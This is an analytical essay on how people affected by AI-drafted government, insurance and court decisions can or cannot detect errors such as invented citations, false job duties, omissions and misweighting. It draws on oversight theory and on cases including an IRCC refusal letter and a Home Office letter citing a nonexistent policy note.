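# Which errors in AI-drafted decisions affected parties can and cannot detect

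## AI-drafted decisions and oversight by complaint

Public bodies, insurers and courts use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to summarise case files, look up rules and draft the reasons for decisions. An AI-drafted decision is one where a language model wrote the text, or the summary or research behind it, and an official then approved the decision. The affected party is the person or organisation whose rights, money or status the decision changes. Institutions often learn that such a decision was wrong only when the affected party complains, so finding errors depends largely on what that party can notice.

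In February 2026 Canada's immigration department (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, or IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing, then a research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) retells the case from the Toronto Star's reporting. The department's reason was that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. Its refusal letter listed her duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. The letter also included a disclaimer that the department had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that a human officer had verified everything the software generated.

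Adé needed only to know her own job to see at once that the duties in the letter were not hers. Her lawyer asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. But the letter could have listed her duties correctly while the officer worked from a summary that left out half a page of her employer's reference. She would then have read a coherent refusal about her real work, with no way to tell that the officer had never seen that half page.

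She could not see what had caused the error she found. Her lawyer believed that the software had "hallucinated", or made up, the job description. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, says instead that the department used a different occupation code from the one she applied under. On that account, a person or a system may have picked the wrong code, and the job duties followed from it. The letter is consistent with both explanations. "I would love to see what the officer saw," the lawyer said, according to the Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

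### What the model does and what the official does

A language model can be used at three points in casework. It can summarise the file, so that the official reads two pages instead of two hundred, search policy and country information for passages that seem to apply, and draft the reasons for the decision. The British Home Office has one tool for summarising asylum cases and another for searching policy, and uses both in every asylum decision, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. There is less evidence about drafting. Kevin J Andrews, a US immigration attorney interviewed for Financial Express' *Can AI improve your immigration approval?*, says that US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses AI systems to draft notices, among other things. He also suspects that some officers use consumer chatbots on their own initiative, which he infers from the wording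 of the notices.

An affected party's chance of detecting an error depends on which of these jobs went wrong. The party can read a false sentence in the drafted reasons. But a gap in the summary or a missed policy passage is in a document that normally stays inside the institution, and the letter just omits the missing material.

The official approves the result and answers for it. In its 2025 briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, IRCC assured parliamentarians that officers make every refusal after thorough review, and that it did not allow generative AI tools to support decisions on applications. By February 2026 it was disclosing such use in a refusal letter, while its new AI strategy kept the principle that no AI tool refuses an application or recommends a refusal. That principle protected Adé very little, because once the officer accepted the description of her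 duties, the refusal followed without a tool having to recommend it.

There is no public account of how an officer verified the Adé letter, which described an immunologist as an electrician, but two commentators offer reasons to expect such lapses. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, points out that the human reviewer often appears only at the end of the chain, when earlier choices have already shaped what there is to review. He is discussing city-wide systems that set their own intermediate goals, which are quite different from a drafted letter, but an official who reads a summary first and the file later (or never) is in a similar position. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own experiments that people who had worked with a system that gave them direct answers relied on it more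 over time, and were worse at detecting even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. This finding is consistent with the Adé letter, but he gives no rate for officials working on real files, so the size of the effect in a casework office is an open question.

The text itself makes the reviewer's job harder. A language model writes piece by piece, each time choosing a probable continuation based on the preceding words and the patterns in its training data. Nothing in that process checks a finished sentence against the file. Giving the model the file makes true continuations more likely, but the model can still add a plausible detail that the file does not contain. Citations and lists of job duties have regular forms, so a model can produce well-formed but made-up ones. When people write, polish is at least a weak sign of care, because an officer who confuses two files often writes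 a muddled paragraph too. Generated prose is equally smooth whether it is right or wrong, so reviewers lose that clue.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

An institution can look for its own bad decisions in two broad ways, both named by McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a paper about the US Congress and the federal agencies it supervises. Members of Congress spent so little effort inspecting what agencies did that many observers thought Congress had given up on supervision. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that these observers were looking for the wrong kind of supervision.

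The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) reproduces their definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress on its own initiative "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to find and discourage violations of its goals. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and interest groups examine administrative decisions, accuse an agency of a violation, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. The same distinction applies to a department, an insurer or a court that supervises its own decisions. In police-patrol oversight, the institution examines decisions without waiting for a complaint. In fire-alarm oversight, it acts when it receives a fire alarm, which is a complaint, an appeal or a request for review.

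The case for alarms is mostly that they save the overseer time. A patrol takes up the overseer's own time, much of it spent on decisions with nothing wrong in them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) argues that alarms let the boss learn of bad performance with little or no effort, because somebody else has done the looking. Alarms can also cover more decisions, since a patrol sees only a sample, whereas everyone who receives a decision can read it. The Congressional Research Service accordingly credits alarms with covering more activities, in greater depth, than Congress could manage alone. Alarms also act as a deterrent, because an official who expects the people she harms to complain has a reason not to harm them, so on this view an overseer who rarely steps in may still be effective.

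The argument for oversight by complaint is appealing when AI drafts the decisions. A department that issues hundreds of thousands of letters cannot check each one against its file without losing the time the software saved. Recipients will read their letters closely anyway, without using any staff time.

### What an overseer can learn from an alarm

The argument for fire-alarm oversight assumes that the people raising alarms are informed, a condition that is easy to miss because it is part of the definition. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe this kind of oversight as receiving signals from "informed parties". They say that an overseer will favour alarms over direct monitoring when both are equally informative, and their paper examines when the two are equally informative.

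In the game, a principal (the legislature) must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing what it would do. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, with the status quo at *sq* and the proposal at *o*, and each player wants the outcome closest to her own ideal point. An informant, called the fire alarm, knows where *o* is. She tells the principal whether *o* is better for the principal than *sq*, and she may lie. With probability *v*, an outside verifier then reveals the truth, and the informant incurs a penalty *t* if she lied. Before deciding, the principal can also spend resources to investigate the proposal herself, which is called the police patrol.

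The alarm's expected penalty for lying is *t × v*. Her gain from a lie is at most the distance between the proposal *o* and the status quo *sq*, because swapping one for the other cannot move the outcome further than that towards her ideal point. If *t* = 0.4 and *v* = 0.25, the expected penalty is 0.1, so she cannot gain on balance by lying about a proposal within 0.1 of the status quo. A principal who hears "better" can therefore rule out lies about proposals that close to the status quo, but not about more distant ones. This is learning in Lupia and McCubbins's sense, because the principal can exclude some possibilities without being certain of the truth.

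They derive four conditions that help a principal learn from an alarm:

- a penalty for lying;
- some costly action that the principal can observe;
- similar preferences on the part of the alarm and the principal;
- a chance that someone will verify the message.

Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but the principal learns nothing if all four are absent. If patrols are also too expensive, the principal effectively gives up control of any decision it delegates.

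Complaints about individual decisions do fairly well on this list. Appealing takes time and often money, and an applicant who misrepresents her history risks worse than a refusal. Complaints do less well on similar preferences, since a refused applicant wants the refusal reversed whether or not it was correct, so they depend mostly on verification. In Adé's case verification was easy, because anyone with her application open could compare it with the letter in a minute.

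All four conditions concern whether the overseer can believe the person who raises the alarm. The model assumes that this person has the relevant knowledge. In Lupia and McCubbins's example, one interest group learns the consequences of a proposal without effort, and the other has to work to learn them. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on the paper, reads this as the difference between organised and unorganised interests. An industry body has the expertise to understand what an agency is doing, while scattered consumers must work to learn it. A person with a single refusal letter is close to the unorganised extreme. She cannot detect some errors however hard she tries, because the institution holds the information she would need to compare with the letter.

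The alarm theory therefore depends on people being able to tell both that a decision has harmed them and that the harm was wrongful. A refused applicant always knows about the harm, but she may be unable to tell that it was wrongful. If she cannot tell, the overseer receives no complaint, just as when the decision was sound.

Affected parties also do not complain about errors in their favour, even obvious ones. Cameron and Gordon summarise a 2003 analysis by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which clients complain when a bureaucrat denies them a benefit but not when one grants it, justifiably or not. They compare these clients to students, who protest about unexpectedly low grades and never about high ones. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, study the general pattern, in which uneven information from outside produces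 uneven control. An institution that corrects only what people complain about will get stricter with the errors that complainants can see and have a motive to report, and will leave the rest uncorrected.

### Four kinds of error

Whether an affected party can detect an error in an AI-drafted decision depends on what they must compare the text with to notice it. This comparator may be the party's own knowledge, a public record, the case file, the law, or the decisions in other people's cases. A checkable error appears in the text, and the party can test it against a record or fact they have. A hidden error is one the party cannot recognise from the decision and what they already know.

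The table sorts errors into four kinds. The example of false content comes from Adé's letter. The example of an omission comes from Andrews, who says that when a sorting tool fails to pick up a document, officers often rely on that result and do not check the file. The other two examples are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | Main comparator |
|---|---|---|
| False content: an untrue statement of fact, or a source that does not exist | A refusal lists control-panel wiring among a biomedical researcher's duties | Own knowledge, or a public record |
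| Omission: a relevant fact, argument or option that the draft leaves out | An officer asks for evidence that is already in the file, because a tool missed it | The case file |
| Misweighting: true evidence with more or less importance than it deserves | One wrong date in a reference outweighs two years of consistent payslips | Other people's cases |
| Wrong legal reasoning: a rule misread or misapplied | An officer demands twelve unbroken months of work where the rule asks for twelve in total | The law |

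Some errors fit more than one kind. A draft that leaves out a document also, in a sense, gives it no weight, and a citation to a nonexistent case is both false content and bad law. The kind of error also doesn't determine by itself whether the error is hidden. The applicant can detect the omission in the table because the officer asks for the missing evidence and she remembers sending it. If the officer had refused for lack of proof without naming the document, the omission would have been much harder for her to detect.

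Officials made all four kinds of error long before they had language models, and they still do. Powell allows that a human officer, an automated tool or some combination of the two can mischaracterise an applicant's duties. In *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, Mach (2026) reports on a Canadian Federal Court case in which the judge found that the phantom citation undermined the decision. An invented source is false content whether a person or a chatbot produced it, and a lawyer finds it the same way, by trying to look it up.

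A list of AI mistakes proves little about AI drafting unless it is compared with the mistakes officials would have made unaided. The comparison needs to cover both how often each kind of error occurs and how easily the affected party can see it. Suppose a drafting tool halves the number of wrong dates and misspelt names, but leaves a relevant document out of the summary a little more often than a tired caseworker would. Complaints would probably fall, even though the decisions could be worse.

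## The steps between an error and a recorded correction

Before a mistake in an AI-drafted decision appears in an institution's records as an error, six things normally have to happen:

1. The error leaves a trace in a document that the affected party receives.
2. The party has the comparator needed to recognise it.
3. She makes the comparison and notices the error.
4. She challenges the decision.
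5. A reviewer, such as a senior caseworker, an ombudsman or a judge, upholds the challenge.
6. The institution records that it made an error.

The process can stop at any step, leaving the error unrecorded. Adé's case passed the first four steps, and the department reopened her file. Even after reopening a file, the department may still not record the error if it logs the new outcome as a new decision or attributes it to extra evidence.

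### Catch probability

The catch probability of an error is the chance that it gets through all six steps. Each step can happen only if the earlier ones did, so the catch probability is a product:

catch probability = P(trace) × P(comparator) × P(notices) × P(challenges) × P(upheld) × P(recorded)

Each factor is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones happened. The table uses invented numbers for two errors from the previous section. In the first, a researcher's refusal listed an electrician's duties. In the second, the decision gave more weight to a wrong date than to two years of payslips. Both errors are visible in the letter, but to recognise the second, the applicant would need to know how officers treat the same wrong date in other people's applications.

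| Step | False job duties | Misweighted date |
|---|---|---|
| Trace in the letter | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Party has the comparator | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Party notices | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Party challenges | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reviewer upholds | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Institution records an error | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Catch probability | 0.243 | 0.0054 |

If the institution makes 1,000 errors of each kind, it will record about 243 of the false duties and 5 of the misweighted dates. A manager who relied on those records would think false duties were 45 times as common, although the two are equally common.

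An error leads to a recorded correction only if every step happens, so the probability of a recorded correction can never be higher than that of the least likely step. If everyone who noticed a misweighted date challenged it, the institution would record 11 corrections instead of 5. If half of the applicants had the comparator, it would record 135.

The formula leaves out one route to a correction. Some people challenge a decision only because they want a different result, without having noticed an error, and the reviewer may then find one. Suppose a fifth of the applicants who don't notice the misweighting still challenge the decision, and the reviewer finds the real fault in a tenth of those cases. At the same recording rate, the institution would record about 15 errors this way, three times as many as through applicants who knew what was wrong. The correction of hidden errors therefore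 depends largely on whether the reviewer reads the whole file or only answers the complaint.

### Who has the comparator

| Comparator | Who normally has it |
|---|---|
| Own knowledge | The affected party, often better than anyone in the institution |
| Public record | Anyone who knows where to look, which in practice often means a lawyer |
| Case file | The institution; the party has only what she sent in and what it sent her |
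| The law | Anyone in principle; lawyers and experienced advisers in practice |
| Other people's cases | The institution; an adviser may know a few dozen |

Affected parties usually have an advantage over the institution only in finding errors that contradict what they know first-hand. An applicant knows what she does at work all day, while an officer who has never met her has only the papers to go on. The institution is better placed to find errors that depend on the case file or on other people's cases, and if it doesn't look for them, nobody else is well placed to find them.

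Checking one sentence of a decision can require several sources. Suppose a letter says that the applicant did not prove two years of residence. She can remember whether she sent her tenancy agreement. To find out whether the officer saw it, she needs the file, including any summary the officer read in its place. She needs to check the law to find out whether the rule requires two years, and only other cases can show whether officers usually accept a tenancy agreement as proof. She might confirm that she sent the agreement and still not know which of the other three points went wrong.

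### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a work in the sociology of law, divides the early steps, from an injury to a dispute, into three stages. In naming, a person recognizes that an experience has harmed her. In blaming, she attributes the harm to someone's fault and believes that something might be done about it. In claiming, she takes the grievance to whoever she thinks is responsible and asks for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if the other side rejects it, even partly.

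Felstiner and colleagues start with harm that nobody has named, which they call an unperceived injurious experience. They imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where radiation gives 30 per cent of the population cancer but only 10 per cent of the population know they are ill. The other two-thirds of those with cancer cannot complain, however good the courts are. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that naming is the critical stage, and that the level of disputing in a society may depend more on what people first perceive as an injury than on any later choice. They also report that most attrition happens early, before the problem reaches any institution.

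A refusal letter doesn't quite fit this scheme. The applicant knows she has lost something, so naming is easy. The difficulty comes at blaming, because she can't tell whether anyone made a mistake. Naming can fail when the decision is partly favourable, because someone whose benefit is £30 a week too low may be pleased with the award.

People who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury, or to voice a grievance if they do. This matters most for omissions. When a summary misses a document and the officer refuses for lack of evidence, the letter implies that the applicant's submission was inadequate. She may well believe this and decide to prepare a better one next time.

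Some harms can be seen only by someone who looks at documents or at many cases together. Felstiner and colleagues give the example of house buyers with unfair loan contracts, whom a researcher could identify by inspecting the paperwork. The buyers have the contracts too, but they don't have the law or other buyers' contracts to compare them with. Asking people about their grievances will not reveal such cases. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* says that surveys of disputes in general cannot capture many unperceived injuries.

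Felstiner and colleagues suspect that measures such as waived court fees and small claims courts mainly help people who have already named their injury and blamed someone for it, and so may widen the gap between them and everyone else. A free and simple appeal against AI-drafted decisions would have the same limitation, because it would raise the fourth factor in the product without changing the second.

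Later researchers have questioned how neatly the stages follow one another. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* reviews 572 articles that apply or cite the framework. It describes the original as linear and stresses how institutions and the other people involved influence a problem as it develops. An applicant may well challenge a refusal out of disappointment, obtain her file during the appeal, and only then discover the error. The six steps are also a simplification, best suited to counting how many errors fail to get past each step.

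### Why people leave a suspected error alone

The fourth step, the challenge, is the one that surveys can measure. Some of the fullest evidence concerns Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British benefit for disabled people. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. For DWP's *PIP Claimant Research*, interviewers questioned 1,205 claimants in the summer of 2017.

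Among people who had not asked for a reconsideration, 60 per cent said they were happy with their award. Others thought a reconsideration would be too stressful (10 per cent), did not expect the award to change (9 per cent), did not know enough about the process (7 per cent) or feared a lower award (5 per cent). Among people whose reconsideration did not raise their award and who then decided not to appeal, 37 per cent thought an appeal would be too stressful, 20 per cent expected no change, and 20 per cent were too unwell.

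The fear of losing out is reasonable. In the same survey, 8 per cent of those who asked for a reconsideration reported a lower award afterwards. According to *The Appeals Process*, a US Social Security Administration leaflet for claimants, an appeal reopens the entire decision, including the parts in the claimant's favour. Someone who suspects a small error in a mostly favourable decision therefore has good reason not to challenge it.

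These figures concern decisions made before officials had language models, but stress and illness are likely to discourage a challenge whether a person or a model wrote the letter. The survey measured dissatisfaction with the award, so the figures don't separate out people who had spotted a specific error. The 60 per cent who were happy must include anyone who didn't know their award was too low.

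The survey also shows that suspicion is only loosely related to evidence. Only 25 per cent of claimants agreed that the reconsidered decision took account of all the information the department had. The figure was 38 per cent among those who now had an award and 15 per cent among those who had none. Few claimants can have seen what the decision-maker read, and many seem to have judged this by the result. If so, some suspected omissions that never happened, and others who were satisfied with their award missed real ones.

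Researchers interviewed 37 claimants for DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), 20 of whom had not asked for a reconsideration. Claimants again described exhaustion and the belief that nothing would change, and some could not recall the letter telling them that they could challenge the decision. One claimant who did ask sent no further evidence because the refusal letter said that the department had been through all her medical letters. She concluded, "well you've seen it all then". A language model can include that assurance as a standard sentence even when the official has read only a summary, and a reader who believes it has less reason to look for an omission.

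The survey answers suggest that many claimants who did not appeal were tired, ill or pessimistic. Disability Rights UK, a campaigning charity, complains that the department often answers criticism by saying that claimants have appealed only 9 per cent of PIP decisions, as if the other claimants were content.

Extra evidence also complicates the last two steps. In the 2017 survey, 65 per cent of claimants who went through a reconsideration sent in additional evidence, and most of them said they were submitting it for the first time. When the award then rises, the department can truthfully say it had new information. It may also have misread the old information, but the higher award doesn't show whether it did, and nobody has to find out before paying the claimant.

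### Errors in the party's favour

All of this concerns people who lose from an error. People who gain from one have no reason to start the correction process, and *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) examines how this affects officials. It covers goods that clients want whether or not they qualify, such as a benefit, a green card or release without arrest. An institution uses officials to allocate these goods because it can't trust clients to choose honestly, and for the same reason it can't trust them to report every mistake.

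In his model, an official receives an imperfect signal of whether a client qualifies for a benefit, and grants or refuses it. The client knows whether they qualify and decides whether to complain. The institution investigates some decisions, more often after a complaint, and penalises the official if it finds she was wrong.

Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that a client does not qualify for a benefit, and the institution investigates every complaint but only 5 per cent of grants that nobody complains about. If she refuses, there is a 10 per cent chance that she is wrong, in which case the client complains and the institution finds the error. If she grants the benefit, there is a 90 per cent chance that she is wrong, but the institution checks only 5 per cent of these cases, so the chance that it finds an error is 4.5 per cent. She is therefore safer granting the benefit, even though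 she is fairly sure the client does not qualify.

The institution can restore the official's incentive to refuse by checking more than about 11 per cent of grants, or by investigating fewer than 45 per cent of complaints. Prendergast concludes that it will do some of both. Although complaints in his model are always justified, the institution ignores some of them so that officials remain willing to refuse. His argument applies where clients and the institution want different things. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) argues that more feedback from clients improves decisions when both want the same thing.

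An official who approves AI-drafted decisions may face a similar temptation, and acting on it takes less effort. She has a reason to check a draft refusal against the file, because it could lead to a complaint, but she can sign a draft grant after a glance because it probably won't. If officials behave this way, the checks meant to catch the software's errors will concentrate on refusals, and mistaken grants will get past both the official and the recipient.

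The US disability benefits system checks favorable decisions without waiting for a complaint. By law, the Social Security Administration must review at least half of the new disability awards that state agencies grant, before they take effect. According to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, the agency completed about 358,000 reviews in fiscal year 2024, including a few thousand of decisions to continue existing benefits. It returned about 14,700 cases to the states for correction, and about 5,700 of those became refusals or terminations. The agency estimates that the reviews cost $74 million and will save $919 million over the lifetime of the cases. It justifies them by accuracy and savings and does not cite Prendergast's argument, but they cover the errors that claimants have no motive to report.

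About 1.6 per cent of the reviewed decisions changed. The rate may differ among unreviewed awards, because the agency did not review all groups equally. It checked 72 per cent of awards to people who qualified under two programmes at once, and 44 per cent of awards under the main insurance programme alone. The agency also expects only about 3,200 of the 5,700 reversals to survive appeal. Claimants have a motive to appeal when a review turns their award into a refusal, and the roughly 2,500 reversals expected to be overturned suggest that reviewers make mistakes, or at least contestable decisions, that come to light only when claimants challenge them.

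### People who receive no letter

Taxpayers bear the cost of a mistaken benefit award, but none of them hears about it. Other errors harm particular people. If an AI-written summary of a planning file omits a flood report, the owner gets a permit and the neighbour downhill may receive no documents. The neighbour's chance of catching the error is then close to zero at the first step, even if she knows more than anyone about where the water goes.

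Oversight that responds only to people who have received a decision can shift harm onto people who have not. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes Prendergast's follow-up study of the Los Angeles police, who made complaints easier to file and began investigating all of them in 1998. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001, and gang violence increased. Prendergast argues that officers avoided confronting suspects because a suspect can complain about an arrest, while the future victims of someone left alone do not know whom to complain about. The article compares Los Angeles only with its own past, so other causes may account for part of the rise in violence. The fall in arrests is more direct evidence that officers changed their behaviour.

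### False alarms

Parties also contest decisions that are correct. Prendergast sets this problem aside by assuming that an investigation always reveals the truth and that complaining is a slight burden, so nobody contests a correct decision. In practice, reviewers make mistakes, and a refused applicant may think an appeal is worth trying. Some claimants DWP interviewed used the reconsideration mainly to express anger at how the department had treated them.

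Unjustified complaints take up reviewers' time and make complaints in general weaker evidence of error. Suppose an institution issues 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. If 60 of the wrongly refused applicants complain and 90 of the others do, 40 per cent of complaints are justified, and a complaint is a good reason to open the file. If complaining becomes so easy that all 1,000 applicants do it, the share falls to 10 per cent, the same as the error rate for all refusals, and a complaint is no longer evidence that a refusal was wrong. Cameron and Gordon describe a similar result for American appeal courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling. If a judge dissents too readily, the Supreme Court may stop paying attention.

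A fee or a long form can discourage unfounded complaints when people know whether the decision was right. Clients in Prendergast's model do know, so even a tiny burden keeps away those with no case. When the error is hidden, an applicant with a good case does not know she has one, and the burden discourages her as much as anyone else. The people who persist will tend to be the healthy, the well-advised and the angry, whether or not their decisions were wrong.

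## Invented sources, wrong figures and false personal facts

False content is the easiest of the four kinds of error for an affected party to catch, because it makes a specific claim that they can refute from memory or with a single lookup. Adé could refute her refusal letter with one fact about her own job. An applicant whose evidence got too little weight has no single fact that would prove the error.

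A specific claim is also easier to review, because the reviewer can repeat the check in about the time it took the party, and there is little to argue about afterwards. An officer can usually offer some defence of the weight she gave to a wrong date, but not of citing a document that doesn't exist. When the content is false, three of the six steps therefore tend to succeed: the party has the comparator, she notices the error, and the reviewer agrees with her.

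### How much each check costs

The table lists these checks roughly in order of how long they take, from seconds to an afternoon for a trained reader.

| Error | What the party has to do | What can defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact about her own life | Remember, or look in her own papers | The fact is old or technical |
| A wrong sum | Redo the arithmetic | The letter gives only the result |
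| A source that does not exist | Search for it | She may have looked in the wrong place |
| A real source, misquoted | Find it and search it for the quoted words | The source is unpublished or costs money |
| A real source that does not support the point | Find it, read the passage and understand it | She lacks the training to judge the passage |

After two legal representatives misused AI, Britain's Upper Tribunal, which hears second appeals in immigration and asylum cases, changed its form for seeking judicial review. A representative must now confirm that every authority cited exists, that a reader can locate it from the citation, and that it supports the proposition of law in question, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools*. These requirements cover much the same things as the last three rows. The requirement about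 locating the source matters because if an officer types the wrong year or reference number for a real document, a search for it finds nothing, just as it would for an invented one.

A false personal fact is also easier to disprove than a false source. Adé's employment reference directly contradicts the letter, whereas someone looking for an invented document can only fail to find it. One failed search is weak evidence that the document doesn't exist, and a person without legal training may well assume that she searched badly. To be certain, she usually has to ask the supposed publisher.

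An invented source is still easier to catch than a real one that the draft misuses, because checking whether a source exists doesn't require reading it. A drafting tool that looks up real documents before it writes should invent fewer titles, but it can still attribute to a real document a conclusion that isn't there. If errors shift from invented sources (third row) to misused real ones (fifth row), affected parties will catch fewer of them, even if the total stays the same.

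### A sum the claimant can redo

Take an invented benefit that pays up to £900 a month. The department ignores the first £300 of a claimant's monthly earnings and takes 50p off the benefit for every pound above that. A claimant who earns £700 should get:

- earnings that count: £700 − £300 = £400
- reduction: £400 × 0.5 = £200
- award: £900 − £200 = £700

Her letter awards her £550. If it sets out the working, she can see that the department deducted £350, which is half of her full £700. The calculation should have ignored the first £300, so she is losing £150 a month. She can prove this using the letter and simple arithmetic.

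Now suppose the calculation followed the rule but started from earnings of £1,000, perhaps because the summary used a month with a bonus. The earnings that count are £700, the reduction is £350, and the award is again £550. Because the arithmetic is correct, she needs her payslip to show that the starting figure is false.

If the letter gives only the award, the claimant can't tell these two errors apart. She can't even tell that there is an error unless she finds the rule and does the whole calculation herself. If the department adds a few lines setting out the earnings, the rule and each step, she can check the award with school arithmetic, without knowing benefit law.

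She can't find every error this way. If a disability that the letter doesn't mention entitles her to keep more of her earnings, the award can be too low even when every line of the working is correct.

### Facts about the party's own life

Adé received her refusal in February 2026, and the department had reopened the file by early April, when Powell wrote about the case. That is quick for a case of this kind, though the officer had missed the error when checking.

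She could prove the error because the letter listed the duties. If the department had written only that her duties did not match the occupation she claimed, she would have disagreed but had nothing to refute. Her request for reconsideration would have looked like those of many other applicants who think the department misjudged their work. An institution could therefore reduce the number of errors people catch by writing vaguer letters, without improving any of its decisions.

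Larger numbers on how often people find false statements about themselves come from medicine, because many American patients can read the notes their doctors write after a visit. Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients at three US health care organisations. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the previous year, 4,830 (21 per cent) said they had found a mistake. About 42 per cent of those called the mistake somewhat or very serious.

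Of the mistakes that patients considered very serious and described in enough detail for the researchers to classify, 27.5 per cent were errors in a diagnosis, 23.9 per cent in the medical history, 14 per cent in medicines or allergies, and 8.4 per cent in tests, procedures or results. In 6.5 per cent, the patient said that the note was about somebody else. Most of these errors concern things a patient knows from experience, such as which operations she has had and which drug gave her a rash.

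The survey suggests that ordinary readers can find errors in what professionals write about their lives. It doesn't show what share of errors they catch, because nobody counted the ones patients missed. The 21 per cent is a share of readers, not of notes. Only about a fifth of the patients invited responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to do so. The researchers also didn't check the reports against the medical records. Some patients will have objected to a diagnosis that was correct but unwelcome, and refused applicants may do the same with a decision.

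The survey is better evidence about whether people notice errors than about whether they challenge them. A patient who tells her doctor about a wrong allergy in her record wants the same thing as the doctor and has no dispute to win, whereas an applicant who reports a false job description is asking the department to reconsider a refusal.

### The country policy note that nobody could find

A Moroccan woman fled to Britain with her child and claimed asylum. She said that she had been forced into marriage as a child, raped and abused for years, and that her husband, a convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim in a letter that cited a Country Policy and Information Note (CPIN) on Morocco, dated July 2021, as evidence that the country offered enough protection to women in her position. In July 2026 an Upper Tribunal judge concluded that "it appears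 that no such CPIN has ever existed", according to The Law Platform, a legal news site, citing the Guardian.

A single citation of this sort can be a major reason for a refusal. These notes collect information about a country and assess whether a particular group is generally at risk there. According to the Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use (accessible)* (2026), officials must apply the assessment when they consider the facts of a case, but they may decide differently if those facts justify it. If a genuine note had reached the conclusion described in the letter, the woman would have had to argue that she was an exception.

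Anyone can look for such a note online. The Home Office doesn't produce notes for every country or topic, but it publishes its current ones on the government's website, and older ones are on the website of the European Country of Origin Information Network. It replaces most notes about every two years, so a note from 2021 could well be among the older ones. A claimant who searched only the government's website and found nothing would therefore have only weak evidence that the note was invented.

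Before the case reached the Upper Tribunal, another judge had relied on the same note to turn the woman down, according to *СМИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (RIA Novosti) that also draws on the Guardian. There is no public explanation of why neither the official who approved the citation nor the judge who accepted it caught the error. One plausible reason is that the citation looked ordinary. Asylum judges see references to these notes all the time, and a judge who trusts the department to cite its own publications correctly has no particular reason to look one up.

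The second judge did look for the note, but neither the public record nor the Home Office team that writes such notes could confirm that it existed. The team's answer turned a failed search into something close to proof. In terms of the six steps, the false claim was in the letter and the comparator was available to everyone, but the error survived because for a long time nobody made the comparison. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, said in a 2025 lecture about invented cases and quotations that "at least such problems can be spotted". Lee quotes her with approval in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*. She is right that they can be spotted, but the Moroccan case shows that they can still be missed when each reader assumes that an earlier one has checked.

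The Home Office's response made the error harder to classify. When asked about the note, the department first pointed to an archive that did not contain it. It later produced a different document, an unpublished internal Country Information Note that it had not disclosed in the proceedings. That document contained no general finding that women who had fled violent husbands or forced marriages would be safe in Morocco. It reported that child marriage was widespread and that Moroccan law did not explicitly criminalise marital rape.

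The error has at least two possible explanations. A language model may have made up the note and its conclusion, or someone may have worked from the internal document but given it the wrong title and got its contents wrong. The sentence in the letter is false either way, but under the second explanation the error belongs in the bottom row of the table, where a real source fails to support the point. The woman could not have caught that kind of error by herself, because the Home Office had never published the document she would have needed to read.

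An invented source in a decision letter is also less likely to be noticed because few people read the letter. An asylum refusal, for example, normally goes only to the claimant and her lawyer, if she has one. Public reports, by contrast, have many independent readers. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy 17 days after publication, and the civil rights group Article One found at least six invented sources among the 67 in its bibliography, according to Rest of World. In Australia, a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the government cited a nonexistent book by a law professor. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, an academic who knew the professor's field, realised at once that something was wrong.

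### The Quebec arbitration

In the third case the affected party was an organisation, an association of residential care providers in Quebec. The association and a public health authority in Montreal had taken a dispute to a private arbitrator, whose award cited scholarly articles and court decisions that did not exist. The Quebec Superior Court set the award aside in a 2026 judgment (2026 QCCS 1360), and Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up* explains the court's reasoning.

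The error could again be checked against a public record. A lawyer who can't find a reported decision in a legal database will soon suspect that it isn't real, and organisations in arbitration usually have lawyers. It is unclear who first noticed the problem, but the correction came only after the arbitrator had issued his award and one side had gone to court.

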